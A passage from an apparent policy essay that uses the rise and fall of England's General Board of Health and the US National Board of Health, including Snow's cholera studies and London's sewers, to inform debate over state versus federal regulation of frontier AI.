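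Bommasani and colleagues did not support or oppose any particular bill. They wrote that "States can pioneer novel policies while working toward harmonization across jurisdictions", because differing rules are costly for developers to follow. They also wanted legislators to be able to change the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, including what those thresholds measure. Thresholds can quickly become outdated as models improve. The frontier models they listed in March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models had far surpassed both by late 2026.

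California passed its frontier AI law three months after the report. If Congress extended that law's rules to the whole country, it would be making local rules national, as happened with Bolton's. But the House draft would override state laws for three years, which would keep states from trying further improvements. A federal minimum standard would still let them do so.

Under Mill's test, the decision to block a dangerous model would probably belong to the national government, like prisons and police, because the harm would not stay in one state. States could keep more freedom over matters such as how local schools or employers use AI.

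Default power would also need some changes to work for AI. In Brentwood the government could hire people to lay the drains that the vestry refused to lay. If an AI company skipped a required safety test, a regulator could hire an outside evaluator and send the company the bill, but only if the law also made the company hand over the model.

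## Why central health boards fell in England in 1854 and the United States in 1883

The General Board of Health lost its leaders in 1854, yet by 1875 Parliament had given ministers stronger powers over local drainage than the Board ever had, with much less protest. Supporters of local control say the Board fell because it was central, and that people like Joshua Toulmin Smith would have resented orders from London however politely officials gave them. Others blame how the Board's members behaved and how Parliament had set it up. The United States offers a second test, because Congress created a National Board of Health in 1879 and let its quarantine powers lapse in 1883.

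### Quarrels with towns and engineers

The General Board was most powerful during epidemics. *Local Improvements And Centralization In Nineteenth-Century England* notes that it could then prosecute local authorities that ignored its regulations, a power it lacked over ordinary drains. Cholera struck in 1848–49 and 1853–54, so many councils probably dealt with the Board when it was issuing hurried orders.

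In ordinary times, disputes could begin with the petition that brought a town under the Act. Lord Seymour, the minister who presided over the Board from 1850 to 1852, later attacked this procedure in the Commons. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that inspectors had no power to check the signatures and would not let other inhabitants see them. In a town with 2,000 ratepayers, 200 could bring in an inspector without the rest being able to find out who had signed. As president, Seymour had removed seven towns from bills that would have put them under the Act.

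The Board's defenders also cited figures. In July 1854, The Spectator reported Lord Shaftesbury, the Board's unpaid member, as saying that 168 of the 182 places under the Act had petitioned for it and that town councils had requested it for the other 14. The MP Richard Monckton Milnes said that only six of the 182 local boards were in dispute with the General Board. These figures weaken the claim that the Board forced itself on the country. But a petition showed only that a tenth of ratepayers wanted the Act, and the count of disputes excluded towns that had avoided the Act.

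Engineers complained that the Board's inspectors rejected their plans. Seymour read out a letter from Robert Stephenson, one of the country's leading engineers, who thought the detailed town plans the Board demanded were a waste of money. Simon says that engineers also resented the inspectors' position over the rest of the profession. Seymour also claimed, without naming a town where it had happened, that engineers and doctors who could not find work would collect a few signatures, and that an inspector who also wanted work would then support them.

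Lawyers also lost business. Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that a private Act cost a town about £2,000 on average, while coming under the Public Health Act cost £150 to £200. He acknowledged that the change had taken "fair and ordinary profits" from respectable men. If all 182 places that came under the Act would otherwise have bought private Acts, they saved about £330,000 in total. Many would probably have gone without one, so the true saving was smaller.

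### The London burial and water schemes

The Board made more enemies in London, where it proposed to run services itself. Its 1850 report on burials recommended closing the city's crowded graveyards and having a branch of central government, presumably the Board, run all funerals. A family would choose a class of funeral and pay one sum for the grave, coffin, transport and service. Steamboats would carry many of the dead to a large riverside cemetery, probably at Erith.

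Parliament passed an Act that August which gave the Board wide powers over London burials, but not the monopoly it wanted. The Board then proposed to buy all of London's private cemeteries, at an estimated cost of £250,000. The Treasury told it to start with two. On 30 January 1851 Seymour moved that the Board accept this, but nobody seconded him, and his colleagues sent the Treasury a seven-page letter objecting to the instruction. Seymour had an official write separately to say that he disagreed with the Board.

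This dispute exposed a fault in the Board's design. The Board had begun with three members, but Southwood Smith's appointment in August 1850 added a fourth, and the president could no longer control it. According to Milnes, Seymour attended only seven meetings. Seymour said he had stopped going because the other members always overruled him. His account is therefore hostile to the Board, but the minutes confirm that he and the Board gave the Treasury opposite advice.

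In 1852 Parliament repealed the burial Act and passed a new law that closed London's graveyards and let local authorities open cemeteries outside the city. The new law kept the Board's main aim but no longer made the Board responsible for carrying it out. Parliament extended the policy to the rest of England the following year.

The Board's water scheme failed more completely. The Board wanted London to abandon its existing supplies and take soft water from about 150 square miles of sandy country in Surrey. It would buy out the private water companies and put water and drainage under a few full-time officials. It promised that both services together would cost 30 to 50 per cent less than Londoners were paying for bad water alone. It also expected soft water to cut the amount of tea they used by a third and save them as much on soap as they were spending on water.

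The government rejected the plan, and an Act of 1852 left the companies in charge. The companies had reason to oppose the plan, but Simon thought the Board had also raised the question too early, because London had no city-wide local authority that could take over its water. Seymour, a critic of the Board, said the public wanted better water so much that any effective government bill could have overcome the companies' opposition.

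Simon wrote in 1890 that such proposals would by then "seem to have come from the moon". But Parliament had readily passed the burial Act in 1850, so most MPs probably did not already oppose central control on principle. They had seen it fail in London before they voted on the Board's future.

### The vote of 31 July 1854

The Board's term under the 1848 Act ran out in the summer of 1854. richardjohnbr describes the last year as an extension granted because of cholera, but the original Act had already allowed for that year. To end the Board, its opponents only had to stop a bill to renew it, not persuade Parliament to abolish it.

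Palmerston introduced that bill in July. It would have continued the Board for two years and let the Home Secretary appoint, dismiss and direct its members. He hoped this would end the disputes with local communities, according to Hansard for 7 July. He later said that people wrote to him daily about drains and epidemics, although he had "not a particle of authority" over the Board.

By the main debate on 31 July, Palmerston was willing to accept a one-year extension of the board and a parliamentary inquiry. All three remaining board members had offered to resign. During the debate, another MP announced that Chadwick's doctors had advised him to leave.

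Seymour still opposed the bill. He agreed that the country needed a public health board and that the Act should continue for another year, but he wanted new members and a head who answered to Parliament. He thought a Home Secretary would simply pass complaints to the Board and defend whatever it replied.

Much of his speech ridiculed the Board. When he asked how it would begin its work on London burials, its members told him they were going to Paris. The Board had printed 6,000 copies of its burial report, when the Commons usually printed 1,000 of a public paper. It had also published a letter of praise that appeared to come from the local board at Leamington. The local board then resolved unanimously that it had never sent or approved the letter.

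Cholera had already reached London by the time Seymour joked that it was always coming when the Board's powers were about to expire. Palmerston reported cases in several parts of the city and warned that thousands might die if the Board's arrangements lapsed.

Other speakers focused on Chadwick. Joseph Henley, who had helped to frame the 1848 Act, complained that the Board's supporters would not be satisfied until everybody agreed to be "cleaned by Mr. Chadwick". Lord John Russell, the former prime minister, praised Chadwick's energy but thought the Board's members had "exaggerated views on the subject of central powers". Twenty years earlier, Russell had told Chadwick that Chadwick took too little account of the English habit of self-government. Just before the vote, one MP asked whether the government would promise to remove Chadwick as soon as possible.

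The Commons rejected the bill by 74 votes to 65. Only 139 of more than 650 members voted, and the bill would have passed if five opponents had changed sides.

*The Times* celebrated the next day, declaring that "nothing autocratic can exist in this country" and that the nation would rather "take our chance of cholera and the rest than be bullied into health". A good part of the editorial concerns the conduct of the Board's inspectors, although people usually quote it as a statement of principle. The longer extract reproduced by Snopes, a fact-checking site, calls the inspectors "arbitrary, insulting, and expensive" and says they should have worked as gently as possible.

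### The second General Board

Parliament replaced the Board within two weeks. The House of Lords hurried the new bill through because of cholera and because the old law was about to expire (Hansard, 8 August). The minister Sir William Molesworth explained that a president would be "solely responsible" for the new Board (Hansard, 4 August). Its other members would be nominal, acting only if he were absent or unable to act.

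The new Board's first president, Sir Benjamin Hall, had attacked the old Board alongside Seymour. In 1855 he introduced a large public health bill. He had to abandon it, but a smaller bill gave the Board power to appoint a medical officer, and Hall's successor chose Simon. Hall would hardly have sought such legislation if he had opposed all central health authority.

But the new Board was never secure. Parliament kept renewing it for short periods, so it could not plan ahead or offer anyone a stable post. Simon recalled that MPs attacked it whenever they debated its budget, because they still bore a grudge against its predecessor. The new Board closed in 1858.

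### Which causes mattered in England

*Local Improvements And Centralization* argues that by the 1850s the English were "in full revolt against the principle of centralization". It cites the fall of the Board and the earlier end of the independent Poor Law Commission, which Parliament replaced in 1847 with a board under a minister. Some people, including the leader writer at *The Times*, clearly objected on principle. But the main speakers on both sides in July 1854 wanted a central health authority of some kind, and Henley proposed the new Poor Law Board as a model.

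The Board's weak accountability explains more of its fall. Palmerston and Seymour disagreed about the bill, but both thought it was a mistake to have a powerful Board that no minister controlled, and this was the main fault the new law corrected. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the second Board had an accountable president and still lasted only four years.

Chadwick's conduct made the attack personal and probably lost the Board votes. He had also made enemies as secretary to the Poor Law Commission, where Russell said many of his proposals had gone against the feeling of the country. Because he was prominent in both the Commission and the Board, it is hard to tell from the Commission's history whether people disliked central bodies or Chadwick himself. But MPs who only wanted him gone could have voted for Palmerston's bill, since Chadwick had already offered to leave.

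The cost to ratepayers seems to have mattered less in the Commons than in the towns. According to Hansard, Seymour complained on 3 August that people had to pay for inquiries and surveys they had not wanted, and he put the cost of the inspectors at £5,350. That was about £29 for each place under the Act. Sewers cost far more, and ratepayers had good reason to worry about them, but the debate of 31 July was mostly about the Board.

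Groups whose interests were threatened organized some of the opposition. Palmerston said that someone had sent circulars to all the towns with local boards, urging them to petition against renewal, and that only two or three had done so. So few petitions are poor evidence of a general revolt by the towns. Water companies, engineers and lawyers had specific grievances and could reach MPs more easily.

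The Act's expiry date explains the timing better than any of these causes. The Board's enemies might have struggled to pass a bill abolishing it during a cholera epidemic. Because the Act was about to expire, they only had to block its renewal, which they did by a majority of nine on a thinly attended evening.

### Yellow fever and the American board

The American board also began with an epidemic, the yellow fever that spread through the Mississippi valley in 1878. Nobody had yet proved that mosquitoes carry the disease, and towns tried to keep it out by stopping ships, trains and travellers. Some posted armed guards in what people called "shotgun quarantines". The National Board of Health's *Closing Argument Submitted to the Committee on Public Health* (1884) cites an estimate that the epidemic cost the country $200 million in lost and obstructed trade.

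Congress created the National Board of Health in March 1879 and in June gave it quarantine powers for four years. Seven of its eleven members came from private life and four from federal departments. Most had other full-time jobs. The Board had no chief executive, so its vice-president, the army surgeon John Shaw Billings, did much of the daily work from Washington.

The Board was less intrusive than Chadwick's in that it mainly gave money and help to state and local boards. It spent more than half a million dollars in four years. After yellow fever returned to Memphis in the summer of 1879, the Board paid for a house-to-house survey of the city and brought in engineers to advise on its sewers. The city's leading citizens thanked the Board's committee with a dinner.

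The National Board of Health's help was less welcome elsewhere. In December 1880 *Sewage of Baltimore, and the National Board of Health*, a notice in a medical journal, objected that the Board had volunteered advice on an expensive system of sewers and given the world a false impression of Baltimore's health. *National Board of Health*, an editorial of February 1880, said that events in Memphis had proved quarantine useless and that the Board would not admit this while it had money to spend on quarantine.

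### Why Louisiana fought the Board

Louisiana had the most to lose from a national quarantine, because New Orleans depended on trade with the Caribbean and Latin America. Joseph Jones, president of the state's board of health from 1880 to 1884, fought "many pitched battles" with federal officials over who controlled quarantine, according to Tulane University. The National Board had opened a quarantine station on Ship Island, off the Mississippi coast, and employed a representative in New Orleans. Local newspapers attacked him until he could do very little.

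Jones's successor, Holt, set out the state's case in 1886, when supporters of the National Board were trying to revive it. He wrote in *The National Board of Health in Its Relations to the Mississippi Valley* that people in Louisiana had at first looked on the plan "with great favor" but changed their minds when they saw that a few men in Washington could close the Gulf ports for six months of the year. Trade would then have to travel by rail to New Orleans's rivals, New York, Philadelphia, Boston or Baltimore.

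Holt produced no evidence that eastern railroads controlled the Board. Most of his argument was a history of canals, railroads and federal spending that had favoured the Atlantic ports. But the danger to trade was real. J. C. LeHardy, a Savannah physician, complained in *The Proposed Yellow Fever Commission and the National Board of Health* that the Board's advice had already closed southern ports for six months a year to ships from places where yellow fever was suspected. A port could not easily recover half a year's lost trade, even if the quarantine later proved unnecessary.

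Holt also argued on principle that the people of a state are the best judges of their own needs. This argument would carry more weight if Louisiana had opposed the Board from the start, but by his own account the state welcomed federal help until it saw what federal quarantine might cost.

### The Marine Hospital Service

The Board had a rival inside the federal government. The Marine Hospital Service, part of the Treasury, ran hospitals for merchant seamen and wanted quarantine powers of its own. John B. Hamilton, who headed the Service from April 1879, spent four years trying to win back the powers Congress had given the Board.

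Hamilton could offer Congress an organization that already existed. It worked with customs officers and the Treasury's fleet of patrol ships, and it had hospitals to run when there was no epidemic. In 1882 it dealt with smallpox on a steamboat in Montana and put a cordon around Brownsville, Texas, to contain yellow fever. The Office of the Surgeon General's *John B. Hamilton (1879-1891)* presents both as quick successes, though it is the office's official biography of a former Surgeon General. The Board pointed out that Hamilton didn't answer the telegram about the steamboat until the next day, and that its own committee could have met by then.

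The rivals argued their case before a House committee in 1884. In *Answer of the Supervising Surgeon-General to the National Board of Health*, Hamilton accused the Board of wasting $2,500 on a rotten canal barge to use as a floating hospital, and $1,678.73 on repairs to it. He also objected to a $300 payment to a Board member for what he called an essay. The three sums came to less than 1 per cent of what the Board had spent. The Board replied that the barge had been sound when purchased and that the "repairs" had included building a hospital ward on the deck.

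Hamilton's more serious charge was that federal aid to local boards was a "corruption fund", because boards would naturally praise the body that funded them. The National Board of Health replied that it had submitted testimonials from only four of the fifteen boards it had aided, and from 23 boards and societies it had not aided. This is a good answer to the charge of buying support, although Hamilton said the Board had also employed many officers of state boards as inspectors and writers.

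### How its powers lapsed

Congress began to reduce the Board's funds in 1880. No epidemic on the scale of the one in 1878 followed, so Congress had less reason to spend money on prevention. *The Annual Report of the National Board of Health*, a summary published in January 1883, attributes the cuts mainly to charges of extravagance. A particularly deep cut in 1882 left barely enough to keep the Washington office open, and Billings resigned in August. Congress also gave Hamilton's service a $100,000 epidemic fund that had been meant for the Board.

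The Board's quarantine powers expired in June 1883 and Congress did not renew them. The Board handed its boats to the Marine Hospital Service that summer and asked Congress the next year to restore its powers permanently, without success. It existed in name until 1893. University of Pittsburgh lecture slides attribute the Board's fall to Louisiana's opposition, which gave Congress many arguments against it, and to public disappointment that it had not done more to control epidemics in the South.

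### What survived, and under whom

| Work | Before the fall | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising English towns' works and loans | General Board of Health | A second General Board, then the Home Office from 1858 |
| Advising on epidemics in England | General Board of Health | A second General Board, then the Privy Council from 1858 |
| Building and running English sewers | Local boards of health | Local boards of health |
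| Federal quarantine stations in the United States | National Board of Health | Marine Hospital Service from 1883 |
| Everyday sanitary work in American towns | State and local boards | State and local boards |

Both countries continued most of the central work under departments that already existed or that a minister controlled. The work also grew in the United States, where Congress added federal quarantine stations in 1888 and in 1890 let the Marine Hospital Service impose quarantines between states against cholera, yellow fever, smallpox and plague. *The New National Quarantine Law*, a September 1888 editorial, says the service had adopted the National Board's methods "with but little change".

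Congress gave another federal body, the Marine Hospital Service, more power over quarantine, which counts against the view that the boards fell because they were central. Supporters of local control can reply that the Service gained its powers gradually, mostly after new epidemics had frightened people, and that English towns kept control of building and running their own works. Both replies concern how a central body should act, and both are compatible with having one.

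The two boards fell for several of the same reasons. Each threatened the financial interests of others, such as London water companies and New Orleans merchants. Neither had a minister who both controlled it and could defend it in the legislature. Each depended on a temporary law, so its opponents only had to block renewal. Critics also suspected both of inventing work to justify their existence. Seymour said the General Board was "always trying to make business", and Holt said that members of the National Board, who were paid only while on duty, had a dangerous reason to find something to do.

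Other causes appear in only one of the two cases. Chadwick's unpopularity had no clear American equivalent, since leading physicians continued to support Billings and petitioned the president to make him the army's surgeon-general. The cost to ratepayers cannot explain Louisiana's hostility to a board that gave money away. The National Board lost support as the danger faded, but cholera was already in London when the General Board lost its vote.

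The fall of two boards doesn't show how often boards with the same faults survive, so it is useful to compare them with one that lasted. England's Local Government Board was just as central, and towns such as Kingston ignored it when they could, but it lasted from 1871 until 1919. It had a minister at its head and a law with no expiry date.

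## What happened when the experts were wrong

The General Board's leaders were wrong about how cholera spreads, though its critics in 1854 complained mostly about its manners and powers. A town that acts on a mistaken theory harms mainly itself and its neighbours, but a central authority can repeat the mistake everywhere at once. This is also a worry with AI because the science of AI safety is so unsettled. London is the best test, since believers in miasma theory controlled its sewers more directly than the Board ever controlled a provincial town's.

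### Flushing the sewers into the Thames

In 1848 the government-appointed Metropolitan Commission of Sewers took charge of most of London's drainage. Its leading member, Chadwick, had told Parliament two years earlier that "all smell is disease", according to The Appendix's *How Victorian London Almost Ended Up with a Roman Sewer*. If he was right, filth was much more dangerous under a house than in the river.

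The old brick sewers were large and often carried little water, so solid waste settled in them and stank. The Commission washed the waste out. In *Cleansing the City*, the literary historian Allen (2008) quotes a surveyor who reported that by February 1849 his colleagues had flushed more than 290 miles of sewers and removed 79,483 cubic yards of deposit, nearly all of it into the Thames.

Several companies pumped drinking water from the same river. The Lambeth Company took its water from the middle of the city, and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company from Battersea, a little upstream. Being upstream gave little protection because the tide carried sewage back up the river. Chadwick knew that sewers polluted rivers but thought the harm was "of almost inappreciable magnitude" compared with that of leaving filth in crowded streets. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport,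 Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) quotes this as the usual reasoning of the time.

Cholera killed 14,137 Londoners in 1848–49, according to the web page *London · Summer 1858*. South London suffered worst. The figures in Simon's *Report on the Last Two Cholera-Epidemics of London* (1856) add up to 6,565 deaths in nine districts south of the Thames, nearly half the total, though about a fifth of the city's people lived there.

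It is harder to say how far the flushing was to blame. Allen emphasizes the sudden discharge, which she says quickly made the river worse. Davenport and colleagues point to earlier changes, starting in 1815, when London first let households connect their drains to the sewers, and continuing with the spread of water closets. The volumes support their view. The Commission took months to flush out about 2.1 million cubic feet of deposit. *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2*, by the journalist Henry Mayhew, puts London's ordinary sewage at 9.5 million cubic feet a day, more than four times as much, though the deposit was much more concentrated. South London had also suffered badly in the first epidemic, long before the flushing.

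The permanent change probably did more harm. As the Commission abolished cesspools, more houses sent their waste to the river every day. Simon found that the Southwark and Vauxhall Company's water was even dirtier in 1853–54 than in 1848–49, and he blamed the larger population and "more extended drainage". The second cholera epidemic was milder across London, but he estimated that the death rate among this company's customers rose from 118 to 130 per 10,000.

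### Snow's comparison of two water companies

John Snow, a London physician known for his work on anaesthesia, had published a different theory in 1849. Cholera began in the gut, so he reasoned that people must swallow its cause. He thought it multiplied inside them and left in their evacuations, which could reach other people on unwashed hands or through drinking water. On this theory, dirty water could cause cholera only if it contained something from a cholera patient.

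John Snow was able to test his theory that contaminated water spread cholera because two water companies served the same streets in south London. The Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall companies had once competed there house by house, and both still had pipes in those streets. Before cholera returned in 1853, the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide and London's sewage, while Southwark and Vauxhall kept its intake at Battersea. About 300,000 people, rich and poor, lived side by side and differed in little except their water.

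In the summer of 1854 Snow took the addresses of people who had died of cholera and tried to find out who supplied water to each house. He asked residents for proof, such as a receipt for the water rate, rather than relying on what they told him. He also tested the water for salt, as he explains in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856). Sea water had come unusually far up the Thames that dry summer, so the Battersea water contained nearly 40 grains of salt a gallon and the Lambeth water less than one.

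These were his results for the first seven weeks of the epidemic, as reproduced in *Snow’s “Grand Experiment”*:

| Water supply | Cholera deaths | Houses | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 1,263 | 40,046 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 98 | 26,107 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 1,422 | 256,423 | 59 |

(The last rate should be 55, but the slip does not affect the comparison.)

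The death rate was more than eight times as high in houses with the Battersea water. But the table included districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall Company supplied, so it was not quite the experiment Snow had described. Those districts might have been unhealthier for other reasons. Snow could not leave them out because he did not yet know how many houses each company served in each district.

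He got most of those figures in 1856 and worked out the death rates for the 21 sub-districts he had visited himself, where the two supplies were largely mixed. Over the same seven weeks, 47 of every 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers died, against 7 of every 10,000 Lambeth customers, a gap nearly as wide as before.

### Why the committee rejected his conclusion

By the time Snow's results appeared, Parliament had replaced Chadwick's Board with the second General Board. Its president, Sir Benjamin Hall, appointed a scientific committee of five eminent men, including John Simon, the statistician William Farr and Neil Arnott, who had helped develop the case for sewers in 1838. The committee's report appeared in 1855 with a 352-page appendix, nearly a third of which was about the weather.

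The committee considered Snow's best-known case, an outbreak around Broad Street in Soho that he traced to a single pump. It saw "no reason to adopt this belief". It said nobody had shown that a patient's evacuations had reached the well, or that people who drank from it had suffered more than their neighbours.

The first objection was fair when the Board's committee wrote it. A local parish committee that included Snow later found that a cesspool lay inches from the well's decayed lining. Someone had rinsed the nappies of a baby with cholera over that cesspool just before the outbreak. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998), in *A Rivalry of Foulness*, think that neither Snow nor the Board's committee knew this when they wrote.

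The second objection was weaker, because Snow had looked for people who got their water from a different source than their neighbours. One of the Board's own inspectors had told him about a widow in Hampstead, miles from the outbreak, who died after drinking water brought from the pump. Workers at a brewery near the pump had their own water supply and escaped the disease.

The committee's theory made such cases easy to ignore. Its members thought an unknown airborne ferment turned decaying matter into poison, in either air or water, so they could explain deaths among people with dirty water as well as among people with dirty streets. Paneth and colleagues argue that the theory predicted too much for anyone to disprove it, whereas the brewery could have disproved Snow's if its workers had been drinking from the pump.

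The Board's microscopist, Arthur Hassall, probably saw the cholera bacterium. He found "myriads" of tiny organisms in every sample of patients' evacuations, but decided that cholera gave them good conditions to grow in, not that they caused the disease.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* suggests a less innocent reason, which is that sanitary reformers had built the sewers that emptied into the Thames and did not want to blame the water.<br>

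That motive is plausible, but *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* offers no direct evidence that this committee had it, and some members' conduct suggests otherwise. Farr had begun to record victims' water supply in 1853, as *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* notes, and he had the local registrars continue Snow's inquiry. The committee also ordered its own study of the two companies.

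### From Simon's report to the epidemic of 1866

Simon published that study in 1856 without mentioning Snow. Over the whole epidemic, he found 130 deaths per 10,000 among Southwark and Vauxhall customers and 37 per 10,000 among Lambeth customers. He called Southwark and Vauxhall's Battersea water "perhaps the filthiest stuff ever drunk by a civilized community" and estimated that two-thirds of the 3,476 customers who died drinking it, or about 2,300 people, would have lived if Lambeth had supplied them.

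Snow thought the true ratio was about six to one, not Simon's three and a half to one. Simon's staff had matched lists of deaths to lists of customers without visiting the houses, many of which had no number or the wrong one. If the companies had equal numbers of customers and lost 600 and 100 of them, and clerks assigned one death in ten to the wrong company, the totals would become 550 and 150, and the ratio would fall from six to one to less than four to one.

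Simon now accepted that dirty water could kill, but he still thought foul air could too. Some doctors outside the government went further. In *Proposal for the Drainage of London* (1857), the physician Hawksley called the evidence that water carried cholera "almost" a demonstration. According to Small's *Florence Nightingale’s Public Health Act, Covid-19 and the empowerment of local government*, Simon was still cool towards what he called Snow's "peculiar doctrine" in 1858, the year Snow died.

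Cholera returned in 1866, mainly to the East End. It killed 89 people in every 10,000 in Poplar but only 4 in Kensington, according to the district figures in *Final catastrophe*. The law by then required London's water companies to filter river water, but investigators found that the East London Company had supplied some unfiltered. In an investigator's recollection in *Cholera*, the company's engineer said nothing had changed, but a record of pump repairs turned up on the third day. Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, credits this epidemic with helping to win official acceptance for Snow's theory, 17 years after he first published it.

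### Small pipes, brick sewers and Bazalgette

The dispute over sewers was partly about size. Chadwick wanted narrow, round earthenware pipes in place of large brick sewers, whose porous walls leaked. A small flow spreads out in a wide sewer, slows and drops its solids, but in a narrow pipe it runs deeper and faster and can keep the pipe clean. The deposits that the Commission had to flush out in 1848 and 1849 were good evidence for his view.

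His opponents were right that a city also needs large sewers. A main sewer has to carry the flow from thousands of houses, and heavy rain as well if rainwater drains into it. A narrow pipe can also block, and nobody can climb inside to clear it.

The quarrel also distracted the Commission from the river. In June 1849 its chief surveyor, John Phillips, wrote an insulting letter accusing it of worrying about "a three inch over a four inch pipe" when London needed an outlet for its sewage away from the Thames. He proposed a tunnel nearly twenty miles long from Twickenham to Plumstead. Chadwick and his majority preferred the engineer Henry Austin's plan to collect the sewage and pump it to farms. The Commission failed to agree, invited plans from any engineer and received 137 (Halliday, 1997, *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*). The minister then replaced the commissioners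 and left out Chadwick.

Their successors included eminent engineers such as Robert Stephenson, but they did not do much better at first. They found none of the plans wholly satisfactory and lacked the money for a scheme of their own. A sewer they began in Victoria Street ran into quicksand and collapsed during the work. It cost £54,866, and the original estimate was £12,300.

Joseph Bazalgette (1819–1891), who had helped to sort the 137 plans, became chief engineer of the new Metropolitan Board of Works in 1856. Two years later a hot, dry summer produced the Great Stink, when the smell of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament and people predicted an epidemic. Parliament quickly funded Bazalgette's plan.

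The epidemic never came. *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?*, a medical article of the time, reports that customs officers who worked on the river had 73 fewer bowel complaints in the four hot months of 1858 than in the same months of 1857. If foul air caused these illnesses, the officers should have had more of them in 1858.

Bazalgette's workers built the system between 1859 and 1874. Large intercepting sewers crossed the old ones, caught the sewage before it reached the river, and carried it to outfalls well downstream. Pumping stations lifted it where the ground was too low. Akehurst's *They say history never repeats, but it rhymes* puts the cost at £6.5 million and notes that Bazalgette made the sewers larger than London then needed. Bazalgette claimed little originality and said he had combined the best features of earlier plans.

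### When the wrong theory gave good advice

Defenders of the sanitary reformers can argue that the mistake hardly mattered because the reformers still built sewers. John Sutherland, the second Board's chief inspector, made this argument at the time, writing that if dirty water was dangerous, the way it did harm was "of very secondary importance". Whether he was right depends on the measure.

| Measure | Did it follow from miasma theory? | Did it follow from Snow's theory? |
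|---|---|---|
| Taking drinking water from above the city's sewage | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying sewage to outfalls beyond the city | Yes | Yes |
| Flushing sewers into a river people drank from | Yes | No |
| Spreading lime on streets to counter vapours | Yes | No |
| Washing hands and soiled linen to stop cholera passing between people | No | Yes |

The first measure is the best evidence for Sutherland. In 1852, before Snow's comparison, Parliament required the companies to move their intakes, largely because the water was disgusting. Simon estimated that the death rate among the Lambeth Company's customers fell from 125 per 10,000 in the first of the two epidemics he compared to 37 in the second. The customers benefited even though most officials did not accept Snow's explanation.

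But the two theories implied a different order of work. Someone who feared foul air would have emptied the cesspools first and dealt with the river later, while someone who accepted Snow's theory would have secured clean drinking water before sending more sewage into the Thames. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company had until 1855 to move its intake, and most of the 2,300 deaths that Simon thought avoidable happened while it was building its new works. Chadwick wanted a cleaner source for London, but the Commission began flushing the sewers before there was one.

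The measures that only miasma theory recommended did little good. Officials spread lime in the streets around Broad Street during the outbreak, but they made no arrangements to isolate patients because they did not believe patients could infect others. Even Sir Arthur Newsholme, a later public health official who broadly shared Sutherland's view, thought the early reformers would have progressed faster if they had been less opposed to the idea of contagion.

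### Would local control have corrected the mistakes sooner?

The Broad Street outbreak supports the case for local control. The parish committee reached the right conclusion about the pump in the same month that the Board's committee completed its report rejecting that conclusion. Snow's main study also depended on divided control. If one authority had given all of south London the same water, he could not have compared the supplies of two companies that had made different choices. Davenport and colleagues think that towns that kept their cesspits and relied on scattered wells may have run less risk of a large outbreak than towns that adopted new sewers early.

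However, most local doctors had learned the same theory as the Board. In a separate inquiry in Munich, Max von Pettenkofer found no link between the city's wells and cholera, and Simon used this finding as a reason to doubt the case against the Broad Street pump. The water companies were no better at finding their own mistakes. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company's directors called their water "unexceptionably good", and its chairman opposed a new source as a waste of capital.

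Hamburg was still making the mistake of supplying unfiltered water from the Elbe when cholera came in 1892. Neighbouring Altona drew its water from below Hamburg's sewage but filtered it through sand. On one street, cholera was rampant in the houses with Hamburg water and absent from those across the way with Altona water, according to *The Book World of Medicine and Science* (1893). Altona's independence protected its own people, but Hamburg had not followed its example in time.

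Snow also needed records from central government. The General Register Office let him copy the addresses of the dead, and the Home Secretary ordered the water companies to hand over customer lists, which Snow later used to compare the mixed districts. Parish officers could have investigated their own pumps, but had no power to make a private company disclose which houses it supplied across south London.

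## Whether sanitary reform saved lives, and whose work did it

English towns built sewers and waterworks on a large scale in the second half of the nineteenth century, and people began to live longer. *Sanitary Investment and the Decline of Urban Mortality in England and Wales* (Harris and Hinde, 2018) puts life expectancy at birth at about 41 years in the early 1840s and about 53 shortly before the First World War. It rose even though a growing share of the population lived in towns, where death rates were higher.

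Anyone who uses sanitary reform to argue for central power has to show that the works reduced deaths and that towns built them because central government forced them to. These claims need separate evidence, because a town could have chosen freely to build a sewer that saved lives, or built a useless one under orders.

### McKeown's case for food and Szreter's reply

In 1976 the physician Thomas McKeown argued that better food had done more than sanitation to reduce deaths. He considered five possible causes: less dangerous germs, greater natural resistance, medicine, sanitation, and better diet and living standards. He thought only the last two had made a large difference, and he estimated how much each had contributed by looking at which diseases had declined.

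McKeown calculated that airborne diseases, such as tuberculosis, accounted for about 44 per cent of the fall in mortality between the mid-nineteenth century and 1901, diseases carried by water and food for 33 per cent, and all other causes for 23 per cent. He reasoned that sewers could not stop people from catching tuberculosis, but that well-fed people would resist it better. On this view, sanitation could explain at most about a third of the improvement.

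McKeown's argument about the limits of sewers was more convincing than his argument about the effects of food. The demographer Robert Woods agreed that falling deaths from tuberculosis had contributed most to the decline in mortality, but he found little evidence that diet was the reason. Hinde and Harris (2019) explain in *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910* that Woods thought the disease had become less virulent, though he had no direct evidence for that either.

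In 1988, Simon Szreter argued that McKeown had overestimated the decline in airborne disease and paid too little attention to the damage rapid growth had done to towns. If towns were becoming more dangerous, sanitation had to offset that damage before death rates could fall. Szreter also pointed out that local authorities borrowed much more for public works after 1870, when national death rates began to fall noticeably.

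Another weakness of McKeown's division of diseases is that sanitation may affect more than waterborne disease. Slum clearance could slow the spread of tuberculosis by reducing overcrowding. Research on Chicago also found that people who survived typhoid were more likely to die of something else in the next year or two, so cleaner water could prevent deaths that doctors attributed to other causes.

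The timing of the loans is weak evidence, however, because food also became cheaper in the last decades of the century. To separate the two causes, researchers had to compare towns that invested a lot with towns that invested little.

### Chapman's estimate from town debts

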